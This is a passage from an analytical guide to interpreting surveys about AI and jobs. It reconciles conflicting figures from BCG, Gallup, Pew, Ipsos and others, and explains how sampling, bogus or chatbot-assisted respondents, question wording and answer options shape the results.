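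The base makes a much bigger difference. In Groundwork's poll, 29% of employed Americans used AI at work at least a few times a week. If 59% of them enjoy work more because of it, that is about 17% of all workers (0.59 × 0.29). This estimate is rough because it combines a survey of 14 markets with a poll of one country, assumes that ordinary American users feel the same way about AI as office staff at large companies, and leaves out occasional users who enjoy it. But it is still a better estimate than 67% of the share of workers who use AI regularly and enjoy their work more because of it.

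### Why BCG found 74% and Gallup 28%

*Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reported that 28% of employees in the same February survey of 23,717 used AI at least a few times a week. BCG's figure for frontline employees is 46 points higher, although its category, "daily or several times a week," describes almost the same frequency.

Part of the confusion is over the word "frontline." Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* contrasts frontline positions with knowledge-based jobs, such as those in technology and professional services. Most of BCG's frontline employees would have knowledge-based jobs by Gallup's definition.

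The gap shrinks when the groups are more alike. BCG's *72％が AI によって仕事に求められるスキルが変わったと回答* (2026), a press release for Japan, gives 62% for frontline employees in the United States. India, at 95%, helped raise the global average. No published figure covers weekly use among American white-collar workers in general, but we can estimate it. Ipsos found that roughly half of them use AI at least a few times a month, so at most about half use it weekly. Among all employed respondents in that poll, 39% used AI at least a few times a month and 29% at least a few times a week, or about three-quarters as many. If the same ratio applies to white-collar workers, about 37% use AI weekly.

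| Group | Use AI at least a few times a week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar non-managers in 14 markets | 74% | BCG |
| White-collar non-managers in the US | 62% | BCG |
| White-collar workers in the US | About 37%, and at most about half | Estimate from Ipsos |
| All US employees | 28% | Gallup |

The choice of countries explains 12 of the 46 points. The restriction to white-collar workers explains about nine more, or 22 at most. Together they probably account for a little under half of the gap, leaving about 25 points. BCG's focus on large companies would explain some of the rest. Timing explains little, since Gallup's share had risen only to 32% by August, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup's figure also includes managers, so removing them to match BCG's definition would widen the gap. The remainder may come from how BCG found its respondents.

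The two surveys also show different patterns of growth. Gallup's figure for weekly use rose from 19% to 28% between the second quarter of 2025 and February 2026. BCG's figure for frontline employees was 52% in 2024, 51% in 2025 and 74% in 2026. The 23-point jump after a year without growth could reflect a real change in behavior or a change in who answered. An analyst who wants to cite the increase should ask BCG for each year's mix of countries, roles and company sizes.

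### Careless and dishonest answers

Opt-in panels also attract people who rush through as many surveys as possible to collect more rewards, and who claim any trait that might qualify them. Pollsters call them bogus respondents, and they can greatly reduce a survey's accuracy. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* drew that conclusion by comparing three of each, using 29,937 interviews from 2021.

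In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested ways to catch bogus respondents. In November 2024, Pew asked 11,114 members of opt-in panels trap questions. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew made up. Eighteen percent fell for at least one of four traps. Pew also tried screening people with a commercial service before a survey started and matching names and addresses to a national voter file.

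| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening service | Voter file match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | None | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a nonsensical, irrelevant or probably AI-written answer in their own words | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost no change |
| Average advantage of an answer that came first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

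Voter matching made matters worse because it removed many honest people who preferred not to give their names and kept some bogus respondents whose details matched a real voter.

People who say yes to everything distort survey results most when the question is about a rare event. Suppose a pollster asks whether workers have lost a job to AI, and the true share is 3%. If 7% of the sample would say yes to anything, the result will be almost 10% (7% + 0.93 × 3%), more than three times the true share. If the true share were 50%, the same people would raise the result only to about 54%.

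Results for young people need extra care, because bogus respondents often claim to be young. In Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine. The article also re-examined an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own probability-based panel, 3% agreed. Writer's figure for sabotage among Gen Z employees could be inflated in the same way if Writer used an opt-in panel, because it also concerns unusual behavior in a young subgroup.

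Screening out bogus respondents does not ensure that the remaining ones resemble the workforce. Before screening, Mercer's sample showed a tie between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, close to Trump's actual win of about two points. After screening, Harris led by between three and seven points. The sample had too many Harris voters all along, but bogus respondents had masked this because they tended to say they had voted for the winner.

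Recent surveys vary in how they screen respondents. WFH Research's *SWAA June 2026* (2026), the questionnaire for a large American survey of working arrangements, flags people who respond from an internet address outside the United States and ends the interview for anyone under 20 or over 70. AAPOR expects pollsters who ran no quality checks to say so. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study, then inviting to the main study only people who gave high-quality answers in the first. This could also exclude hurried or less educated workers, so the pollster would need to recheck the mix of respondents afterwards.

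### Answers from chatbots

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways AI can enter a survey: a person asks a chatbot for help with an answer, a person gives an AI agent a link to a survey, or an agent holds a panel account and takes surveys with no human involvement. They argue that researchers who warn of an existential threat have not separated these cases. One author works for Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and another used to advise it.

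The best evidence on how often people use chatbots to answer online studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific members who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the members had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the members produced 64% of those. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had banned AI. The true share of assisted submissions could be higher than 1%, because most of the members also used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not collect.

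Checking only open comment boxes would miss some chatbot use. About half of the assisted submissions included help with multiple-choice questions, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector does not check. More than half included help with a personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference. In a worker survey, such help would mean that a chatbot supplied the worker's opinion of AI.

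Estimates for fully automated respondents vary more. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents on 10 platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's MTurk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures, with 6% to 41% of participants failing AI tests on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people who took the same tests in person. Some of the online failures may be careless humans or people using a chatbot, so 41% is not a reliable count of agents. It is still high enough that analysts should ask which platform a pollster used.

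The different platforms and tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Mercer classed about 1% of written answers as probably AI-generated, but that was in 2024, and Mercer may have missed less obvious ones. Lin (2026) warns in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that AI agents can now pass nearly all of the usual quality checks. For now, human carelessness appears to be the larger problem. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human answer quality between types of platform had an effect several times larger than agents or chatbot help did. Panels that recruit their own members did best, and marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels did worst.

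Online panels may also exaggerate how many people use AI, even when every member is honest, because people who do paid tasks on a computer are likely to have tried AI sooner than bus drivers. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific members, most of them British, in July 2026, and about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. That figure includes personal use, so it is not directly comparable with Gallup's 32% for use at work.

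### Who had no chance to answer

**People without jobs** are missing from most surveys of workers, including Gallup's and Epoch AI's. Groundwork Collaborative's poll included them and found that 41% of the unemployed thought AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of people with jobs. Only 224 of the 1,533 respondents were without a job, so the 41% has a margin of error of about seven points, but the difference is too large to be chance alone. Including the unemployed raised the overall figure by only one point, to 28%, because they are a small part of the labor force. Leaving them out therefore has little effect on an estimate for all workers, but it excludes the people who know most about losing a job and looking for another.

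**Contractors** can also fall outside the sample. Gallup surveys only people who work full or part time for an organization, which leaves out many of the self-employed. One in five workers told Epoch AI that AI had taken over a task that they or their team used to give to a contractor or coworker. That survey reached people who had stopped sending out the work, but it could not reach a contractor who had lost the work and found nothing else.

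**People without internet access** cannot join an opt-in panel, as ACF notes, and about 5% of American adults do not use the internet at all. Ipsos gives a tablet and an internet connection to recruits who lack them. Few people without internet access are likely to use AI at work, so panels that exclude them will slightly overstate its use.

**People who never use AI** are a much larger group. In Groundwork's poll, 36% of employed people said they never used it at work. Surveys of AI users alone miss the reasons people have for not using it. Among employees in Gallup's February survey who had AI tools available but did not use them, 46% preferred to keep working as they did, and about four in ten were ethically opposed to AI, Carrier Management reported. About a quarter had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful.

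A survey of regular users can overstate how much workers like an AI tool, because people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it. Suppose 100 employees try one and 60 of them enjoy their work more as a result. If 30 of the other 40 give up on it, a pollster who later surveys the remaining 70 users will find that 86% enjoy their work more.

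## Read the exact question

Surveys of the same people in the same week can produce different percentages if the questions differ. The effect of wording is usually hard to measure because pollsters rarely change a question while keeping everything else the same. The US Census Bureau came close to doing this in a survey of firms in November 2025.

### How new wording changed the Census Bureau's AI figure

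In September 2023, the bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey began asking firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services." In November 2025 the bureau replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions," and the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

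Under the old wording, the share rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025, as Goldschlag notes. The new wording therefore added more in one step than the previous 20 months of growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the figure stayed between 17% and 20% over the next six months, as one would expect if the jump came from the wording and not from a rush of new users.

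The new wording also changed the comparison between industries. Allen calculated that reported use rose by 10.6 points in professional services, such as law and accounting, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing. These are relative increases of 47% and 159%, so professional firms went from almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use to less than three times as likely. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI could already say yes to the old question, but a furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements probably could not.

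The designers of the old question deliberately worded it narrowly to capture significant use of AI. A business that needs AI to make its product uses it differently from one that has only automated its customer service. But the Census Bureau had also been looking for a broader measure. It asked for approval to run cognitive testing, in which researchers interview a few respondents to find out how they understand a draft question. The bureau wanted to check that new questions about other business functions and workers' tasks measured what it intended. Two supplements to the survey, one covering more AI technologies and the other more business functions, found higher rates of use than the single question did.

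The old wording had caused confusion for two years. Worker surveys found that 35% to 40% of Americans used AI on the job, while the Census Bureau found that only 5% to 7% of firms did. Worker surveys also showed higher AI use in the United States than in Europe, while firm surveys showed the reverse. Some researchers concluded that American firms were adopting AI slowly while their employees adopted it quickly.

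Much of the explanation is that the European Union's survey lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them for any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing or sales and only about 21% use it in production. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production. In early 2025, 7% of American firms reported using AI in production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied the European pattern to that figure and estimated that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose.

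The new American question found only half that many. The St. Louis Fed suggests that a list of eight technologies prompts firms to report uses that a single general question misses. The European pattern may also not hold in the United States, in which case the 34% was too high. The remaining gap between American firms and workers mostly reflects how many people large firms employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 32% of firms used AI under the new wording when each firm was weighted by its number of employees, which is close to the figures from worker surveys.

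### What counts as AI

Attitude questions have the same problem, because people may have different technologies in mind. In October 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed American workers about AI. The questionnaire, *American Trends Panel Wave 157*, first explains that employers and workers can both use AI, and that its uses include collecting data, making decisions and completing tasks. A cashier who has just read this may think of software that schedules shifts, when they might otherwise have thought of ChatGPT. Pew asked about chatbots in separate questions that named ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

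In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked 6,594 people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence." The question itself does not define that phrase, so some respondents may have been thinking of medical research and others of layoffs.

### One answer or several

Pew Research Center asked workers whether they felt hopeful, excited, worried or overwhelmed about the future use of AI in the workplace, with a separate yes or no for each feeling. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* reports that 52% were worried, 36% hopeful, 33% overwhelmed and 29% excited. The figures add up to 150% because people could say yes to more than one.

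Some workers were both worried and hopeful. Pew did not ask these questions of the 17% of workers who had heard nothing about AI in the workplace, so 83% answered them. If the published figures are shares of all workers, as Pew's figures on job opportunities are, then 52% were worried and 36% were hopeful. These add up to 88%, so at least 5% of workers said yes to both, and the true overlap is probably larger. About 63% of the workers who answered would then have been worried (52 ÷ 83).

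Blue Rose used a forced choice, in which respondents must pick one of the statements offered. Its result, 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic, looks much more cheerful than Pew's. The format cannot explain the whole difference, because the two surveys covered different people at different times and only Pew asked specifically about the workplace. But a worker who was worried about their job and hopeful about new medicines could tell Pew both, and would have had to pick one in Blue Rose's survey.

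Even surveys that allow several answers can differ in how they ask for them. In 2018 Pew Research Center (2019) gave a random half of 4,581 adults a list of misfortunes, such as losing a home to foreclosure, and asked them to select all that had happened to them or their immediate family. The other half answered yes or no to each item. Pew ran the test because the two formats sometimes give very different estimates. Pollsters also use "forced-choice" for the yes-or-no format, so an analyst who sees the term should check the questionnaire.

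### Two claims in one option

Blue Rose also asked people to choose between two priorities for the federal government. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* quotes the first as "help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI." The second was incentives for American tech companies to keep innovating so the country beats its rivals, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs." Most respondents chose help for workers.

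ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology policy think tank, objects that the question assumes a conflict between workers and companies, and argues that the result is no evidence of what people want from AI policy. That goes too far, since the answers do suggest that most people would put displaced workers first if they had to choose. But the result does not show that they oppose incentives, because respondents who wanted both policies, or incentives without the job losses, had no option that matched their view.

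Sometimes the bundling happens after the interviews. A poll by HarrisX and Merit America, a job-training nonprofit, covered workers earning under $50,000. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 52% were fearful or unclear about how AI could affect their jobs. People who are unclear about the effect may not be afraid of it. If one in ten of that 52% were unclear but not fearful, about 47% of the workers polled would be fearful. The same poll found that 49% thought they could lose their job to AI and 56% thought they might have to change jobs, so whether the headline's "most" is right depends on what "threatens" means.

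A question can also cover several people's jobs at once. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. A retired teacher who worries about a working spouse is part of the 53%, and someone in a household with four earners has four jobs to worry about. The figure is a reasonable measure of how many households feel exposed, but not of how many workers fear for their own jobs.

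### Statements to agree or disagree with

In May 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether they agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses for American workers in the next ten years. Verasight published the result under the title *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses*. Another 21% neither agreed nor disagreed.

Some honest people, like the bogus respondents in opt-in panels, tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* found that this tendency makes false beliefs look more common than they are when researchers ask people whether they endorse a statement. It could also inflate agreement with a forecast about AI. If 10% of Verasight's respondents would have agreed with anything, excluding them would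 still leave a majority of about 64% (58 ÷ 90), but the same correction would lower a reported 53% to about 48%.

An agree/disagree statement becomes even harder to interpret if it contains more than one claim. In December 2025, Verasight asked people whether the threat of AI replacing jobs would decrease if employees became more "AI-savvy" and used AI to raise their productivity. *Americans are split on whether working alongside AI will protect jobs* shows that about a third agreed, a third disagreed and a third did neither. A person who thinks more productive staff let an employer cut jobs would disagree. A person who thinks AI was never a threat to jobs has no good answer, and may have been counted in the middle third with people who had no opinion.

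### Whether people can say "no difference" or "not sure"

Pew asked workers whether AI in the workplace would lead to more or fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. It also offered "will not make much difference" and "not sure." Only 6% expected more opportunities, 32% expected fewer, 31% expected little difference and 13% were not sure. The other 17% had not heard of AI in the workplace. An advocate could describe these answers in very different ways:

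| Possible headline | Calculation |
|---|---|
| A third of workers expect AI to reduce their job opportunities | 32% of all workers |
| More than eight in ten workers who expect a change say it will be for the worse | 32 ÷ (32 + 6) = 84% |
| Six in ten workers do not predict any real change in their opportunities | 31% + 13% + 17% = 61% |

All three headlines are accurate. If Pew had offered only "more" and "fewer," the public might have seen something like the second headline without knowing about the third. The figure might not have been exactly 84%, though, because the people in the middle might have split in different proportions.

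The polling firm RMG Research asked registered voters, "Over the long term, will AI create more jobs than it eliminates?" In July 2025, 24% said yes, 42% said no and 34% were not sure, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters*. Since there was no option for "about the same," the 42% includes anyone who expected AI to create exactly as many jobs as it eliminated. By December, "no" had risen to 49% and "yes" had risen slightly to 27%, while "not sure" had dropped to 24% (Napolitan News Service, 2025). The undecided may have turned pessimistic, but readers who saw only the "no" figures might think that optimists had changed their minds.

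### By when

Most forecasts of job loss become more pessimistic over longer horizons. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) surveyed full-time workers aged 20 to 59 in the United States and Japan for *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper. The median respondent expected generative AI to replace 10% of current jobs within one year, 20% within five years and about 30% within ten. The same people would look far calmer in a poll that asked only about the next year than in one that asked about the next decade.

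Pew's phrase "in the long run" sets no date. For a 62-year-old worker, the long run may begin after retirement, so "not much difference" could mean that AI will be harmless or that it will arrive too late to affect them. Questions about a respondent's own job also often use a different time horizon from questions about the whole economy, which is one reason the results of the two are hard to compare.

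### What happens when people read something new

Researchers can measure how easily opinions change by randomly assigning people to receive different information and then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any large difference in their answers must come from what they read.

*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) surveyed 5,147 people in early 2019 who had a job or were looking for one, 3,066 in the United States and 2,081 in Germany. Its questions covered digital technology in general, including robots and big data as well as AI. One group read that such technology does not necessarily reduce employment, and saw a summary of a study that found no fall in hours worked as robots spread. This group worried less about rising unemployment than a control group that read nothing, by 0.15 standard deviations. That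 is a small effect, roughly enough to move someone in the middle of the control group to its 44th percentile. The group was also slightly less afraid for their own jobs, but that difference could be due to chance.

Another group read that robots had moved employment from low-skilled to higher-skilled workers. Their views hardly changed, probably because almost 90% of people already expected the effects of automation to be unequal. The researchers also had a group answer the policy questions before the questions about automation, which made no notable difference. This makes the undisclosed question order in Groundwork Collaborative's poll slightly less worrying, although the experiment tested only one change in order.

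The reassuring information did not change average demand for government help. After reading it, people who had been optimistic about technology wanted less help, those with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists wanted about the same amount as before. Arntz and colleagues suggest that some neutral respondents may have come to see the problem as manageable, and therefore worth a policy response.

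Aoki and colleagues analyzed the answers of 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese workers in 2024. They told one random group that a well-known study estimated generative AI could replace 14% of jobs, and told another that the figure was 47%. The two groups' ten-year forecasts then differed by only about three points in each country (33.7% and 36.9% in the United States, 29.6% and 32.7% in Japan). Nearly half of the Americans and almost 60% of the Japanese did not change their ten-year forecast.

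The wording of the information itself posed a problem. The original studies had estimated how many jobs were "exposed" to automation. Aoki and colleagues chose "replaced" because they thought respondents would interpret "exposed" in different ways, though they acknowledged that "replaced" could make AI sound worse. A recruitment company, Indeed Recruit Partners, funded the survey.

The largest of these experiments tested political arguments. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Random groups read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked, "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" In the control group, 64% said yes. The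 pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Respondents' estimates of their chance of losing their job did not change significantly.

A change in answers may not lead to a change in behavior. About 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they would sign a petition on AI, but only about 3% did so when given a link. In an experiment with employers in Germany's tax advisory sector, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) found that information about automation raised their plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the jobs the firms advertised over the following months.

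### Whether movable answers are real opinions

Most people did not repeat the figures they had just read, which suggests they already had opinions about AI and jobs. Aoki and colleagues gave their two groups figures that differed by 33 points, but the groups' forecasts differed by only about three. In the American sample, respondents who were unsure of their ten-year forecast moved about 15% of the way toward the figure they had read, while those who were confident moved only about 5%. This is reasonable, because new evidence should have more influence on people who know less to begin with. It also makes sense that people's fears about their own jobs barely changed in either of the other two experiments, because workers have better evidence about their own workplace than a paragraph in a survey can provide.

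Some of the changes in people's answers are harder to defend. About a fifth of the Americans moved their one-year forecast away from the figure they were shown. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, all three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. People reasoning from the content would not normally respond the same way to opposite arguments. Just reading about AI seems to have made some respondents more willing to support any AI policy, so a questionnaire with a long introduction could have the same effect.

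The effects may also be short-lived. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views. They may have forgotten the statements, or what they cared about may have changed in the meantime because of the US election and the collapse of the German government. Arntz and colleagues followed up with Americans after four weeks and could not tell whether the effects had lasted.

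An analyst can use these results to judge how solid a majority is. Support for intervention was roughly 61% with the optimistic statement and 71% with the pessimistic one, a gap of about nine points, so a majority wanted it either way. A 53% majority could disappear under a different but equally fair framing. As the Census Bureau's figures show, changing what a question refers to can have a larger effect than any argument, so the analyst should check the definitions first.

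How much democratic weight an answer deserves depends partly on why it changed. If a worker stops supporting a rule after learning what it would cost, the second answer is a better guide to what they want, though the first was not necessarily meaningless. If an answer changes only because an option was listed first, neither version deserves much confidence.

### Questions to ask about any questionnaire

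- What counts as AI, and what counts as using it?
- Whose job is the question about: the respondent's, anyone's in the household or everyone's?
- Could respondents choose more than one answer?
- Could someone accept one half of an option and reject the other?
- If respondents had to agree or disagree with a statement, did the pollster also test the opposite statement?
- Could they answer "no difference" or "not sure," and does the headline leave those people out?
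- By what date would a predicted change have to happen?
- What did respondents read or answer just before the question?
- Has the pollster changed the wording since the last survey in the series?
- Would the majority survive a swing of nine or ten points?

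## Reconcile surveys with opposite majorities

In June 2026, 67% of people in the American workforce told Ipsos that AI in workplaces would make the worker experience worse. In the same poll, which Groundwork Collaborative paid for, 68% of people with jobs expected AI to improve their own job or have no effect on it. A union could accurately quote the first figure and a software company the second. An analyst who receives both needs to find out whether the two majorities disagree.

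### Four facts to write down first

Before comparing two percentages, the analyst should write four facts beside each one:

- whose job the question is about
- who answered
- what period the answer covers
- which answers the pollster offered

Where the two figures differ on any of these, the analyst can ask whether one person could honestly give both answers. For example, a worker asked an economy-wide question could say that AI will eliminate jobs, and the same worker asked an own-job question could say that it won't eliminate theirs. If the difference lies in the base or the answer options, the analyst can usually calculate how much of the gap it causes, and only the remainder needs another explanation.

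The same people answered all the questions in the Groundwork poll in one sitting, so neither timing nor sampling can explain why the answers differ.

| | US economy | Own line of work | Own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | How AI will change "the worker experience" | What impact AI is having | How AI will affect the job |
| Who answered | 1,533 people with a job or wanting one | The same 1,533 | The 1,309 with a job |
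| Period | Future, no date | Now | Future, no date |
| Neutral option | None | "AI is not impacting my line of work" | "AI won't affect my job" |
| Better | 30% | 36% | 34% |
| Worse | 67% | 28% | 24%, and another 6% expect AI to replace the job |
| No effect | Not offered | 34% | 34% |

The economy-wide question was a forced choice, and its "worse" option combined two claims, that AI would eliminate jobs and that it would put workers under more pressure to be productive. Someone who expected more pressure but no job losses would probably have picked that option.

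We can estimate how much the missing neutral option matters. If everyone who chose "AI won't affect my job" had been forced to pick a side, and had split in the same proportions as the others, 47% would have expected their job to get worse or disappear (30 ÷ 64). On the economy, 69% of those who answered chose "worse" (67 ÷ 97). The gap between the two questions falls from 37 points to 22, so the difference in answer options may account for about 15 of the 37 points.

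If 67% expected AI to make things worse for workers in general and 68% expected no harm to their own job, at least about 35% (67 + 68 − 100) must have held both views. The exact minimum is slightly lower because people without jobs did not answer the own-job question, but it is still roughly a third of workers.

A single word in a news report can blur this distinction. NationofChange's article about the poll, *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse*, opened with an accurate sentence about "the worker experience." But the headline says "their jobs," and only 30% of employed respondents expected AI to worsen or replace their own job, so the headline more than doubled the true share. Groundwork Collaborative, which might have welcomed the mistake, kept the answers separate in its brief and described the two-thirds as a view "on a macro scale."

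### Five American figures from 2026

The five figures below come from 2026 polls of Americans, and the share who expect or fear job losses ranges from 6% to 71%. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about the whole country, and Reuters and Ipsos asked about households. Two figures come from separate Gallup surveys. Saad (2026) reported on worry in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, and Kemp reported on how likely workers think they are to lose their jobs. The 6% is from the Groundwork poll.

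| Figure | Whose job | Who answered | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (Pew Research Center) | Everyone's in the US | 3,488 adults, June | Next 20 years | More, fewer, not much difference, not sure |
| 53% fear AI could put someone out of work (Reuters) | The respondent's or anyone's in the household | 4,531 adults, June | None reported | 37% did not worry at all; 10% were unsure or gave no answer |
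| 27% worry that technology could make their job obsolete (Saad) | The respondent's | Workers, August | "Near future" | Worried, not worried |
| 18% say AI or automation is likely to eliminate their job (Kemp) | The respondent's | 23,717 employees, February | Five years | The 18% combines "very" and "somewhat" likely |
| 6% say AI will replace their job (Ipsos) | The respondent's | 1,309 people with jobs, June | No date | Five descriptions of AI's effect |

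Pew's finding that 71% expected fewer jobs is compatible with all the other results, because Pew didn't ask how many fewer. If AI eliminated one job in 100 over 20 years and created none, the 71% would be right, and so would the 99 workers in 100 who had expected to keep their jobs. Employers can also shrink their workforce without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. This would hurt people looking for their first job, whom a survey of employees does not reach.

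Pew surveyed all adults, including retired people, but this does not explain its high figure. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that between 72% and 74% of each age group under 65 expected fewer jobs, compared with 63% of people aged 65 and over. A sample of only working-age people would have produced a slightly higher figure.

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within 10 years, compared with 71% in Pew's survey, which asked about 20 years. Most people are more pessimistic about longer periods, so Gallup's figure should be the smaller one. The answer options could explain the difference. Fourteen percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure," and among the rest, 83% expected fewer jobs (71 ÷ 86). If Gallup did not offer "not sure," 83%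 is the better figure to compare with its 79%.

The household figure of 53% is about twice the 27% of workers who worry about their own job. Much of this gap is expected because the household question covers several people. If each worker had an independent 27% chance of being worried, at least one person would be worried in 47% of two-earner households (1 − 0.73²). But many adults live with only one earner or none, so household size cannot explain the whole gap. Reuters reported that 37% did not worry "at all," which suggests that the 53% includes people who worried only a little. Gallup's workers had to choose between "worried" and "not worried," so someone with a mild concern could easily have picked "not worried."

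**Gallup's 27%** measures worry rather than probability. The question asks whether workers worry about each of several things happening to them personally, and Gallup (2023) published its wording and earlier results. In 2023, 22% worried that technology would make their job obsolete and 20% worried that they would be laid off. Workers can be laid off for many reasons other than technology, so if these answers were probabilities, the layoff figure would probably be clearly higher. An employer might move someone whose job has become obsolete to another post, and the two-point difference could be chance. But workers were probably expressing how alarming each prospect felt.

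Worry has clearly grown since Gallup began asking in 2017, when the figure was 13%. According to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report on the poll, 27% is the highest Gallup has recorded. The seven-point rise in the past year is less certain. Gallup's 2023 sample of 491 employed adults had a margin of error of five points. If the 2025 and 2026 samples were about as large, the margin for the change between them would be about seven points (√(5² + 5²)), so chance could account for much of the rise. The 2017 question was also worded slightly more broadly ("obsolete or unnecessary"), so the long-term growth is probably a little larger than it looks.

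**The 18% and the 6%** both measure what people expect to happen to their own job. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis found that in most of four Gallup survey waves, only 3% to 4% of workers thought it "very likely" that they would lose their job to technology within five years. Most of Kemp's 18% must therefore have chosen "somewhat likely." Ipsos had no such option, so a worker who saw a 40% risk had to choose between "AI will replace my job" and four descriptions in which AI was unlikely to replace the job, would not replace it or would not affect it. Many such workers probably chose one of the four. The 6% is therefore closer in meaning to Gallup's "very likely" than to its 18%.

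### How large the remaining gap is

Matching the wording of survey questions shows how much of the difference between workers' answers about their own jobs and about the whole economy comes from the respondents rather than the wording. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, describes its own survey of this kind in *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. It asked more than 1,500 American workers two nearly identical questions, which had the same kinds of options and no time limit.

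| | Jobs in general | Own career |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat | 42% | 24% |
| Neutral or no impact | 24% | 38% |
| AI is an opportunity | 28% | 31% |
| Unsure | 6% | 7% |

The 18-point gap is close to the 22 points left in the Groundwork poll after the adjustment for its missing option. Almost all of the difference went to the neutral answer, and only three points went to "opportunity." Workers were more likely to expect no effect from AI on themselves than on others, but they did not see it as much more promising for themselves.

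British workers show a wider gap. In a survey for King's College London in April 2026, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI and 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* reports almost the same British figures, 70% and 39%, from a YouGov poll for Udemy, which sells online courses. Udemy has an interest in telling workers they underestimate their own risk, but the similar King's result suggests that this interest did not create the gap. The American figures in the Udemy poll were 72% and 47%. Someone with a secure job can reasonably worry about a recession, so the two questions in these surveys match each other less closely than EIG's do.

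### Are workers too optimistic about themselves?

People often rate their own prospects above those of others. In the King's survey, 60% of the public thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own. The same habit could make workers underestimate the risk to their jobs.

Polls that ask only whether there will be fewer jobs cannot test whether workers accurately judge the risk to jobs overall and to their own, because a pessimistic view of the economy and a calm view of one's own job can both be correct. Testing this requires numerical estimates. If both judgments were accurate, the average chance workers gave of losing their own job would equal the share of all jobs they expected to disappear.

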